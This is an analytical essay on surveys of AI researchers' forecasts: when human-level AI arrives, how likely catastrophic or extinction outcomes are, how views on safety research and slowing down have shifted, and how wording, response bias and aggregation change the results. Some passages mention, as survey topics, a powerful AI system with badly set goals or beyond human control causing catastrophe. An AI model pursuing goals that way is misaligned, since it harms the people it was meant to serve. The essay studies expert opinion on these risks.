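The two comparisons don't cover identical lists of tasks, so they may both be right about different things. If they do describe the same opinion, experts' forecasts moved earlier and then later within six years, and the nearly unchanged HLMI date doesn't show all of that movement. Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues also defined human-level machine intelligence differently, as the point at which machines can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks. "Almost all" is easier to meet than ESPAI's "every", so their results can't be used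 for the years missing from the HLMI series.

The most recent large set of expert dates comes from the eighth wave of the LEAP panel, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave 2050 as the date for AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 2047.

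The institute's date of 2050 isn't directly comparable with the earlier dates of 2061, 2060 and 2047, because the institute asked a different group of people a different question, about a different level of AI. The change from 2047 to 2050 therefore doesn't show that experts have become slightly more cautious since 2023.

| | HLMI in ESPAI | AGI in LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task, including physical ones | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
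| Standard to beat | Human workers | A professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 performance |
| Cost | Lower than that of human workers | Up to five times that of human workers |
| Availability | Feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it | On sale commercially |
| Event to forecast | Machines reach the standard | More than half of LEAP's panellists agree that AGI exists |

Some of these differences should make LEAP's date earlier. A system could qualify even if it can't fix a pipe, or if it costs more than the people it replaces. The requirement for agreement probably makes the date later, because a system could meet the standard for several years before most of the panel accepted that it had. The net effect is unknown.

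LEAP's dates also assume that a majority of panellists would agree that AGI exists before 2100. Before asking for a date, the institute asked how likely this was, and the median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that AGI arrives later or never.

Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% removes the condition and gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. This is only a rough estimate because it combines the medians of two separate questions, but it puts the experts' even-odds date several years later than 2050, the date most readers will remember.

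LEAP has only this one reading for its AGI date so far, which isn't enough to show a trend. The panel has two readings of AI's expected effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. These are modest changes over nine months, and they concern the size of AI's effect more than the date of AGI.

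The spring forecasts may have become outdated quickly. The institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey opened. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress that the median expert expected by December had already happened. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were forecasting in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably surpass teams of the best human AI researchers during 2027, although they are a small team of forecasters and not a sample of the field.

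## How have experts' views on the risks moved?

Researchers expect human-level AI thirteen years sooner than before, but the best-known figure on how they see its risks has stayed the same. The median respondent to ESPAI put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though other answers in the same surveys changed a good deal.

For this question, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". There is no deadline, so someone who thinks HLMI is two centuries away can still give "extremely bad" 5%. The table gives the main results reported by Grace and colleagues.

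| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Respondents giving it at least a 10% chance | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Respondents wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

AI Impacts used the word "unsafe" in the title of its report on the 2024 survey round, but its announcement gives no probabilities, so the series of estimates ends in 2023.

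### How the median stayed at 5%

People tend to answer questions like this in round numbers, which makes the median hard to shift. In 2023, 42% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, 20% gave it 5% or a little more, and 38% gave it 10% or more. The median was in the 5% group, and would have stayed there even if either of the other groups had been a few percentage points larger.

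In 2022 the median was much closer to rising. That year 48% of respondents answered 10% or more, and if about another 2% had done so, the median would have doubled from 5% to 10%. The share then fell by ten points, to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%.

That fall is more than four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between two samples like these), which is too large to be chance. But it may be partly due to people quitting the survey partway through. In 2023, 2,704 of the 2,778 respondents answered the question, but in 2022 only 559 of 738 did, probably because so many left before the end. On the extreme assumption that all 179 missing people would have answered below 10%, the 2022 share would have been 36%, and there would have been no fall. If they had answered like the 2023 respondents, the 2022 share would have been about 46%, and most of the fall would remain.

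Part of the fall in the mean seems to be a move towards the middle of the scale, which makes it less reassuring. Grace and colleagues found that the average probability of extreme outcomes, good and bad together, also fell slightly.

Most experts had never held either extreme view. In 2023, 64% of survey respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

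It is still a little odd that experts' average estimate of the risk fell in the same fourteen months in which their forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts judged the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Their forecasts implied about five times as much risk under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this was because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

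ESPAI respondents may think differently. The institute also asked people to compare two speeds, which makes the connection obvious, whereas AI Impacts asked about dates and outcomes separately. Or the respondents may have seen the connection but thought that something else had improved. Governments started to discuss regulating AI in 2023, and two widely signed letters about AI safety came out that year. The published averages don't show which explanation is right.

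### Falling optimism, and a dip in 2019

The median chance that researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. It was still 20% in a survey by Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues in late 2019. If the surveys are comparable, researchers became less hopeful between late 2019 and the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

The same survey makes the 5% series look less steady, because in 2019 the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Researchers may have become calmer after 2016 and then more worried again, but the dip is weak evidence of that. The 2019 question set a lower bar for human-level AI than ESPAI does, and a less capable machine is presumably less likely to cause human extinction. A median can also fall from 5% to 2% when fairly few people change their answers, just as it can stay at 5% when many do.

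Other surveys from the period used such different questions that they can't fill in the missing years. Grace and colleagues cite several of them:

- In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked computational linguistics researchers whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.
- In 2023, the polling organisation The Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end". 72% were optimistic and 17% were pessimistic.
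- In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

The 36% is hard to interpret because researchers who give catastrophe the same 5% chance could answer differently. One might call it plausible because 5% is high for something as bad as a nuclear war, and another might disagree because it probably won't happen. Karger and colleagues' figures cover only extinction and have a deadline, so they should be lower than ESPAI's even if the experts hold the same views. The difference between their AI experts and their superforecasters is more informative because both groups answered the same question, and the AI experts gave about eight times the probability that the superforecasters did.

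### Safety research and the alignment problem

The clearest change since 2016 is that more researchers want society to give AI safety research higher priority. AI Impacts defined this as research aimed primarily at minimising the risks of AI rather than at making AI more capable. In its surveys, the share who said society should prioritise such research "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

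Only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the 19-point rise is still about four times its standard error. The further two-point rise by 2023 could easily be chance. As with optimism, nearly all of the measured change happened before ChatGPT's release.

The percentages may understate the change, because respondents compared the priority they wanted safety research to have with the priority it had at the time. If society was already giving safety research more priority in 2023 than in 2016, a person who asked for "more" in both years was asking for a higher level in 2023.

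AI Impacts added an example about bias to half of its 2023 questionnaires to check whether a broad definition of safety had caused some of the agreement, since almost nobody opposes work on making AI less biased. The answers barely differed between the two halves.

Researchers also came to take more seriously the argument, made by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A very capable system that pursues the goal it was given could do great harm if the goal leaves out something people care about. This is a common way to explain the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people intend.

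In 2023, 54% of respondents called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They rated it as more important, more difficult and more valuable to work on now than the 2016 respondents had. But they didn't generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Someone could hold all of these views if they believed, for example, that the problem will matter a great deal but that nobody can make much progress on it until the systems are closer to existing.

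In 2022, 59% of the researchers surveyed said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 55% said so. At least some researchers who want more safety research must therefore also think that much of the public's concern comes from misunderstanding.

### Which risks worry researchers most

The average estimate of the chance of extinction is a poor measure of what concerns researchers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these respondents, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% thought the same of the manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian rulers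 using AI to control their populations.

Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven scenarios by the share of respondents who were extremely concerned about them, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh. They note that a scenario can be concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the answers don't separate the two. AI Impacts first asked the question in 2023, so there is no trend yet.

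O'Donovan and colleagues' 2024 survey had similar results. According to the technology news outlet Tech Brew (2025), 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they concluded that most researchers aren't preoccupied with existential risk.

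This is sometimes taken to contradict ESPAI, and I think it mostly doesn't.

A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks a flood of false information is nearly certain will probably name false information as the bigger worry. Answers to an open-ended question about the greatest worry show which risk comes to mind first, but not how many people would give a smaller but serious probability to another risk.

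### Support for slowing down

In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally, so they didn't have to worry that a careful country or company would fall behind.

| Preferred speed | Share of respondents in 2023 |
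|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more people therefore wanted faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%), and few wanted a drastic slowdown.

In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If the respondents and the question were similar to those in the survey three years earlier, support rose from about a third to more than half, a larger shift than any in the risk estimates.

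But the two results alone don't establish a trend. The 2023 question was about what speed would make people optimistic, which isn't quite the same as what policy they would support, and "stop" was not among the answers. Even with identical wording, a survey with more safety researchers or fewer students could produce a different majority. Sandle sees the result as a sign that unease about the pace has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. That had arguably happened by 2023, when 35% of a broad sample of AI authors preferred slower progress.

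*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of frontier AI companies, calls for the tools to set the pace of AI development, but not for a slowdown. It warns of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it and wrote of a "possible need" for coordination. An employee who thinks a slowdown might become necessary could sign the statement and still answer "current speed" on a survey.

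### Do worried researchers reply more often?

Many headlines about the 2023 results reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from people in the field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, and Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part. Some critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

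One of Dietterich's complaints was that some questions required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. But AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three direct questions, none of which included that assumption, about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median probabilities were 5% for any such outcome from future AI advances, 5% for the same outcome within a hundred years, and 10% for one caused by people's inability to control AI.

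The 5% can't be explained by the assumption inflating the answers, because the question that contained it had the lowest share of people answering 10% or more, at 38%, compared with 41% to 51% for the direct questions. Van Erven's objection that the questions never specify how AI would cause extinction is a better explanation. The answers do look rough. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than AI-caused extinction overall, since it is only one form of it, yet its median was twice as high.

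The other main criticism concerns who replies to the surveys. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suggested to Scientific American that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of an extremely bad outcome, so junior respondents are unlikely to have skewed those estimates much, but people keen to be heard still might have.

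Self-selection can affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event a version of the direct extinction question. Before the event, their median answer was 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend an evening discussion of existential risk are not a random sample, though this audience also differed from the researchers in other ways and answered more than two years later.

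Grace replied to the charge in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have based their decision to take part on their views about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

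She also looked at how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% called the topic a particular interest, which gives a rough upper limit on how many belonged to the AI safety community. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median chance of an extinction-level outcome was still 5%.

I find this a convincing answer to the claim that safety enthusiasts produced the 5% median. Responses to the general question about outcomes also support it. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if everyone with a particular interest was among them and we removed them all, about 53% of the remaining respondents would still have answered 5% or more, so the median would not fall below 5%.

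But removing enthusiasts doesn't correct for sceptics who didn't respond. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people could make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high. If it were, and all of them would have answered below 5% while the other non-respondents would have answered as the respondents did, the share answering 5% or more would again be about 53%.

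A more general tendency for less worried researchers not to reply would matter more. Suppose half the field put the risk at 5% or more, and 17.4% of that half replied, compared with 12.6% of the other half. The overall response rate would be 15%, and 58% of the replies would put the risk at 5% or more, both matching the 2023 survey. But the true median would be on the edge of falling below 5%. This difference in response rates is modest, smaller than the one AI Impacts found between women and men, and nobody has measured whether it exists. The vague invitation makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out.

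The bias would have to be much larger to make the concern go away. Among respondents, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Even if researchers with that view had been three times as likely to reply as everyone else, about 17% of those invited would hold it.

The reply also applies mostly to the median, which a small group of very worried people can hardly move. Such a group can move the mean much more. If a tenth of the 2023 respondents had given an average of 40%, they would account for four of the nine percentage points in that year's mean. The 95% completion rate is also only for 2023. In 2022, far more people dropped out and the mean was higher.

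People who had thought little about the topic gave the same median answer, 5%, as the whole sample. This shows that enthusiasts didn't create the 5%, but for some of the people who had barely considered the question, it may just be a convenient way to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace accepts that the figures are rough guesses. She argues that they are still useful because people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey is easily good enough to refute that.

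AI Impacts could test the 5% figure itself by offering a few hundred randomly chosen non-respondents much more than $50 to answer a single question about extinction. If most of them replied, comparing their median with the 5% would show fairly directly whether people who don't usually respond are less worried.

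## How much do the answers depend on how the question is put?

Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved 14 years earlier. Within the 2023 survey, changing the format of the question moved the date by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69 years. These comparisons are unusually clean because AI Impacts randomly assigns the version each respondent sees. The groups are similar apart from chance variation and answer in the same month, so the differences can't be explained by who was asked or by people changing their minds.

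### Years or probabilities

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 875 people by what year there would be a given chance of high-level machine intelligence, and asked another 837 how likely it was by a given year. The first group's answers put an even chance at 2040, and the second group's put it at 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, so it partly reflects a decision to use both formats equally.

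The same factor of two appears in the answers before any curve fitting. In Adamczewski's tables, the median respondent who filled in years gave 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. The median respondent who filled in probabilities gave a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40.

The effect appears for other milestones too. When people were asked for the probability that retail sales would be automated within 20 years, the median answer was 50%. When they were asked for a number of years instead, about 85% answered 20 or fewer. The effect also went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

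Grace and colleagues report the effect without explaining it. Respondents may take the numbers in the question as hints. Someone given 10, 20 and 40 years may assume these are sensible dates to spread the probability over, and leave some for later years. Someone given 10%, 50% and 90% has to name a year for each, which is awkward if they think HLMI may never arrive. Some people wrote "never" or "infinity", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years, but others may have settled for a large ordinary number.

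The longest span in the HLMI question is 40 years, while the questions about single tasks and occupations go up to 50. If the numbers do act as hints, this could affect the answers. AI Impacts introduced the difference by mistake in an earlier round and has kept it so that the rounds stay comparable.

Some respondents also misunderstood the format. In 2023, 206 of 2,752 people gave at least one set of answers in which the probability that something had happened fell as time passed, which is impossible. AI Impacts discarded those answers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the public, used the same two formats but first explained what answers such as 0%, 50% and 100% mean.

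A wording effect that stays the same from one survey round to the next can't create a trend, but it can change the size of one. Suppose people asked to give probabilities always predict a wait twice as long as people asked to give years. If the predicted wait falls from 26 years to 17 among those giving years, it falls from 52 to 34 among those giving probabilities. The same change of mind then shows up as a drop of nine years in one format and eighteen in the other.

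### Tasks or occupations

Among respondents who gave their answers in years, the median wait for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is about tasks, was 20 years. For full automation of labor (FAOL), which is about occupations, it was 70 years. Averaging therefore doesn't create the gap between the two, which is 69 years in the averaged forecasts.

The word "occupation" is only one of three differences between the questions. The HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question did not. People who got the FAOL question had also just forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues did not vary these differences one at a time, so the experiment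 shows only their combined effect.

The assumption about disruption probably explains only a small part of the gap. A respondent who fears a war or a collapse of research should give a later date when the question doesn't rule these out. But in Adamczewski's recalculation, the chance of FAOL by 2051 is 20%, while the chance of HLMI by then is already above 50%. For disruption alone to explain this difference, respondents would have to expect it to block HLMI in at least 60% of the cases where HLMI would otherwise have arrived by 2051. It is hard to believe that AI researchers are that pessimistic about the next few decades.

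The earlier questions are a more likely explanation. Naming the last occupation to be automated makes people think about the hardest case just before they forecast when all occupations will be automated. The most common choices in 2023 were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77) and healthcare (56), so many respondents seem to have picked work like their own.

However, respondents give late dates even before they reach the FAOL question. In Grace and colleagues' chart of the 2023 forecasts, the dates for surgeons and AI researchers both come after the date for HLMI, even though HLMI would have to do both jobs. So does the date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which AI Impacts asked about as a single task. This suggests that the HLMI answer may be the outlier. People who consider "every task" at once seem to give an earlier date than people who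 consider one hard example.

Another possibility is that the two questions describe different events. Bouchard's critique of LEAP, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), uses the gap as an example of how much wording matters. Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's researchers, replied that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent. An occupation involves taking responsibility and winning customers' trust, and respondents may have counted these despite their instructions. Sarma and colleagues made a similar mistake about FAOL, though they presumably had more time to think about it than survey respondents, who typically took 16 minutes to complete the whole survey.

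The thirteen-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is smaller than either wording effect. This is a good reason to distrust 2047 as a date, but a weaker reason to distrust the shift, because the forecasts for both HLMI and FAOL moved earlier when AI Impacts repeated the questions. Each expected wait became about 35% shorter. The match may be partly luck, since between 2016 and 2022 the wait for HLMI fell by 18% while the wait for FAOL rose by 18%.

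### Percentages or odds

A far larger wording effect comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risk. The respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. When Karger and colleagues asked 912 of them for a percentage, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. For comparison, the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 6% for the tournament's experts and 1% for its superforecasters.

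In a follow-up survey, Karger and colleagues showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then asked people to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower than 5%.

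Accounts of this experiment differ on what the question was. Bouchard says it was about human extinction, while Grace and colleagues say it was about existential risks from AI. Karger and colleagues asked about both. The 5% and the 1 in 15 million are for extinction from any cause. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% and 1 in 30 million, which differ by a factor of 600,000.

Karger and colleagues changed both the examples and the format at once, and either could lower the answers. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%", so someone who wants to express the same mild worry might choose longer odds. That effect is surely much smaller than 750,000-fold. The examples may have lowered the answers more, by encouraging people to think in millions, whereas a percentage scale encourages whole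 numbers between 1 and 99. A cleaner experiment would also give some people percentages with examples and others odds without them.

It isn't obvious which answer is closer to what people believe. The institute notes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that estimates of tiny probabilities are known to be unstable. People tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks them to think about it, and then they overestimate its probability.

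Grace doubts that the 5% median in ESPAI is a badly expressed version of a tiny number, and gives her reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ*:

- Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers were also confused attempts at tiny numbers.
- She knows of only one experiment that has found the effect, and even if it is real, the answers in odds may be no more reliable.
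- If thinking about other rare events lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should give lower ones. In 2023 they gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those who had thought little.

The first argument is weaker than it looks, because it applies equally to the graduates. They could also have entered 0 or 1, and their median was still 5%, but it fell to 1 in 15 million in the follow-up. One objection to the last argument, which Grace and colleagues raise themselves, is that people may think a lot about AI risk because they are already worried.

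AI researchers could still be harder to sway than the public. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts because most of them had already formed considered views. That is less true of ESPAI's respondents, few of whom had a particular interest in the subject. The effect could also be thousands of times smaller and still matter, since dividing an estimate of 5% by just 100 gives 1 in 2,000.

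AI Impacts could find out by giving the odds version to a few hundred randomly chosen respondents. It has asked for a percentage every time, so for now the evidence that the median has held steady at 5% is stronger than the evidence that 5% is the right figure.

### From answers to a curve

The analysis has an effect of its own, which a small example can show. Suppose that three respondents fill in the number of years until they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The simplest of the gamma curves that AI Impacts fits to such answers depends on a single number m, the wait until an even chance:

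F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

On this curve, the chance that HLMI has not yet arrived halves every m years. The invented answers below fit such curves almost exactly, with m equal to 10, 20 and 100.

| | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 1.5 | 10 | 33 |
| Respondent B (the median) | 3 | 20 | 66 |
| Respondent C | 15 | 100 | 332 |
| Average of the three curves | 2.9 | 23 | 175 |

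After 23 years, the curves for A, B and C give HLMI probabilities of 80%, 55% and 15%, which average 50%. The average curve therefore reaches 50% three years later than the median respondent's. The difference is much larger at the 90% mark. A and B are practically certain of HLMI within 175 years, but the average can't reach 90% until C's curve reaches 70%.

If C had given times five times as long, with a 50% chance in 500 years, the group's forecast would have reached 50% in 27 years instead of 23. The median respondent's forecast would still have reached 50% in 20 years.

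A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. Adamczewski found that the worst fits match two points and are far from the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Still, when Adamczewski switched to curves that pass through every point, the combined forecast hardly changed.

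The method of combining the curves matters much more. The last row below shows Adamczewski's preferred method, which gives HLMI and FAOL equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

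(Adamczewski's recalculated date for FAOL differs slightly from the published 2116.)

The 50% date in the last row is 26 years later than 2047, twice the thirteen-year shift, even though no respondent changed an answer. The pooled forecast also looks more certain, because it takes 55 years to go from 20% to 80%, while the averaged HLMI curve takes 79.

Neither the mean nor the median is clearly the right average to use. Unlike the median, the mean depends on how far the extreme answers are from the rest. Adamczewski chose the median mainly because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years.

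Some people recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to very confident answers. If two people answer 1% and 10%, and the 1% is then changed to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But this method doesn't work with answers of 0% or 100%, which many ESPAI respondents gave.

If HLMI and FAOL are different events, the pooled date of 2073 isn't a forecast of either. Adamczewski argues that readers will remember a single date anyway, and that AI Impacts already pools people who filled in years with people who filled in probabilities. He also accepts that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable here, since part of the apparent disagreement comes from the questions. His reanalysis covers only the 2023 round, so it doesn't show how large the shift since 2022 would be under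 his method.

### When the definition changes

Different surveys define human-level AI differently, and their respondents were not randomly assigned, so the groups may not be comparable. ESPAI's definition requires machines to do "every" task, while the one used by Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues requires "almost all". Someone who expects a few tasks to be automated much later than the rest could give dates decades apart under the two definitions. For example, a researcher who expects machines to do nearly everything by 2035 and the last few tasks by 2070 would give a date 35 years later in ESPAI than in the other survey. This could look like growing scepticism even if the researcher's views had not changed.

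LEAP's definitions differ even between questions put to the same panel. In LEAP's first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and counted a capability only if it cost no more than the salary of a suitable human professional for the same working time. In the spring 2026 question about AGI, the limit was five times the human cost.

Both questions compare AI with professionals as they were in 2025. ESPAI compares machines with "human workers" and gives no year. In 2016, few workers had much help from AI, whereas many now use it every day. A respondent who reads the question literally could therefore be comparing machines with more productive workers than in 2016, although the wording is the same. A fixed year avoids this problem, but respondents in the 2030s will have to remember what professionals could do in 2025.

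People also interpreted the same scenario differently. In the slowest one, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Bouchard considered this close to AGI and objected that leaving out an option like stagnation might lead respondents to expect faster progress. Murphy replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow". He also reported that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, so they and Bouchard disagreed about what AI could already do.

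Identical wording can also go out of date. In 2023, ESPAI's question about recognising an object after seeing it once still said that deep networks "currently" often need hundreds of examples, and cited papers from 2015 and 2016. ESPAI also asks when AI will write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade and passes plagiarism detectors. In 2016, passing the detectors meant that the AI hadn't copied the essay, but a respondent in 2023 might also have thought of software that detects AI-written text.

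AI Impacts makes small edits to keep its task descriptions accurate, but the edits can change the answers. Even identical wording doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so respondents may have pictured a different kind of machine when they read the same HLMI question fourteen months later.

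## How much of the change comes from new people and how much from changed minds?

Wording can explain little of the thirteen-year drop between 2022 and 2023, so either different people answered or people changed their minds. The evidence points mostly to changed minds, but it is indirect because the same researchers were not tracked from one ESPAI survey to the next.

### Splitting a change in two

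The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the standard method in 1955 to compare rates, such as death rates, between populations with different make-ups. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately developed a version that uses regression to handle many traits at once. Economists still use it to study pay gaps.

With w₁ and w₂ again standing for a group's share of the first and second sample, and m₁ and m₂ for its average answers, Kitagawa's version of the split is

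Σ (w₂ − w₁) × (m₁ + m₂)/2 + Σ (m₂ − m₁) × (w₁ + w₂)/2

The first sum is still the effect of the changing mix, and the second is still the effect of changing opinions. Averaging over the two surveys avoids having to choose one as the baseline, a choice that could affect the result.

The split is exact for a mean, such as the averaged probability of HLMI by 2047 or the percentage of respondents who want more safety research, but not for a median. Suppose 51 researchers expect HLMI in 100 years and 50 expect it in 10. The median is 100 years, but if one of the 51 retires and is replaced by someone who expects it in 10, the median falls to 10 years.

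The 50% date is less fragile, because it comes from an averaged curve, but it isn't an average of the groups' dates either. Suppose one group gives HLMI an even chance of arriving within 10 years and an equally large group gives it an even chance within 40. The average of the two waits is 25 years. But if each group's curve has the form 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the number of years until that group's 50% date, the averaged curve reaches 50% after about 19 years. Averaging the groups' dates is therefore a shortcut that works reasonably well for small changes in the mix of groups but badly for large ones.

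### Where researchers studied

The largest difference that ESPAI has found between groups of researchers is regional. In 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If their share of the sample rose by 20 percentage points and nobody changed their mind, the average date would move earlier by about

0.20 × 11 = 2.2 years

That is far less than 13 years. Even if the share of graduates of Asian universities in the sample rose from zero to 100%, the date would move by only 11 years.

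The gap was much larger in the 2016 survey. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America in 74. With that 44-year gap, the same 20-point rise would move the date by 8.8 years, about two-thirds of the drop between 2022 and 2023.

But this gap is only between Asian and North American graduates, so the larger figure applies only if Asian graduates replace North American ones. Europeans' forecasts fell between the two. A fairer comparison would use the 2016 gap between Asian graduates and everyone else, which we can estimate from the published figures. About a third of respondents whose region was known had studied in Asia. If they expected a wait of 30 years and the whole sample expected 45, the others would have expected about 52, a gap of about 22 years.

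The table shows what each gap implies. The Asian share actually rose by about 5.5 points between 2016 and 2023, from 33% to 39%.

| Gap | Effect of a 20-point rise | Effect of a 5.5-point rise | Rise needed to move the date 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 years (2023, everyone else) | 2.2 years | 0.6 years | More than 100 points |
| 22 years (2016, everyone else, estimated) | 4.4 years | 1.2 years | 59 points |
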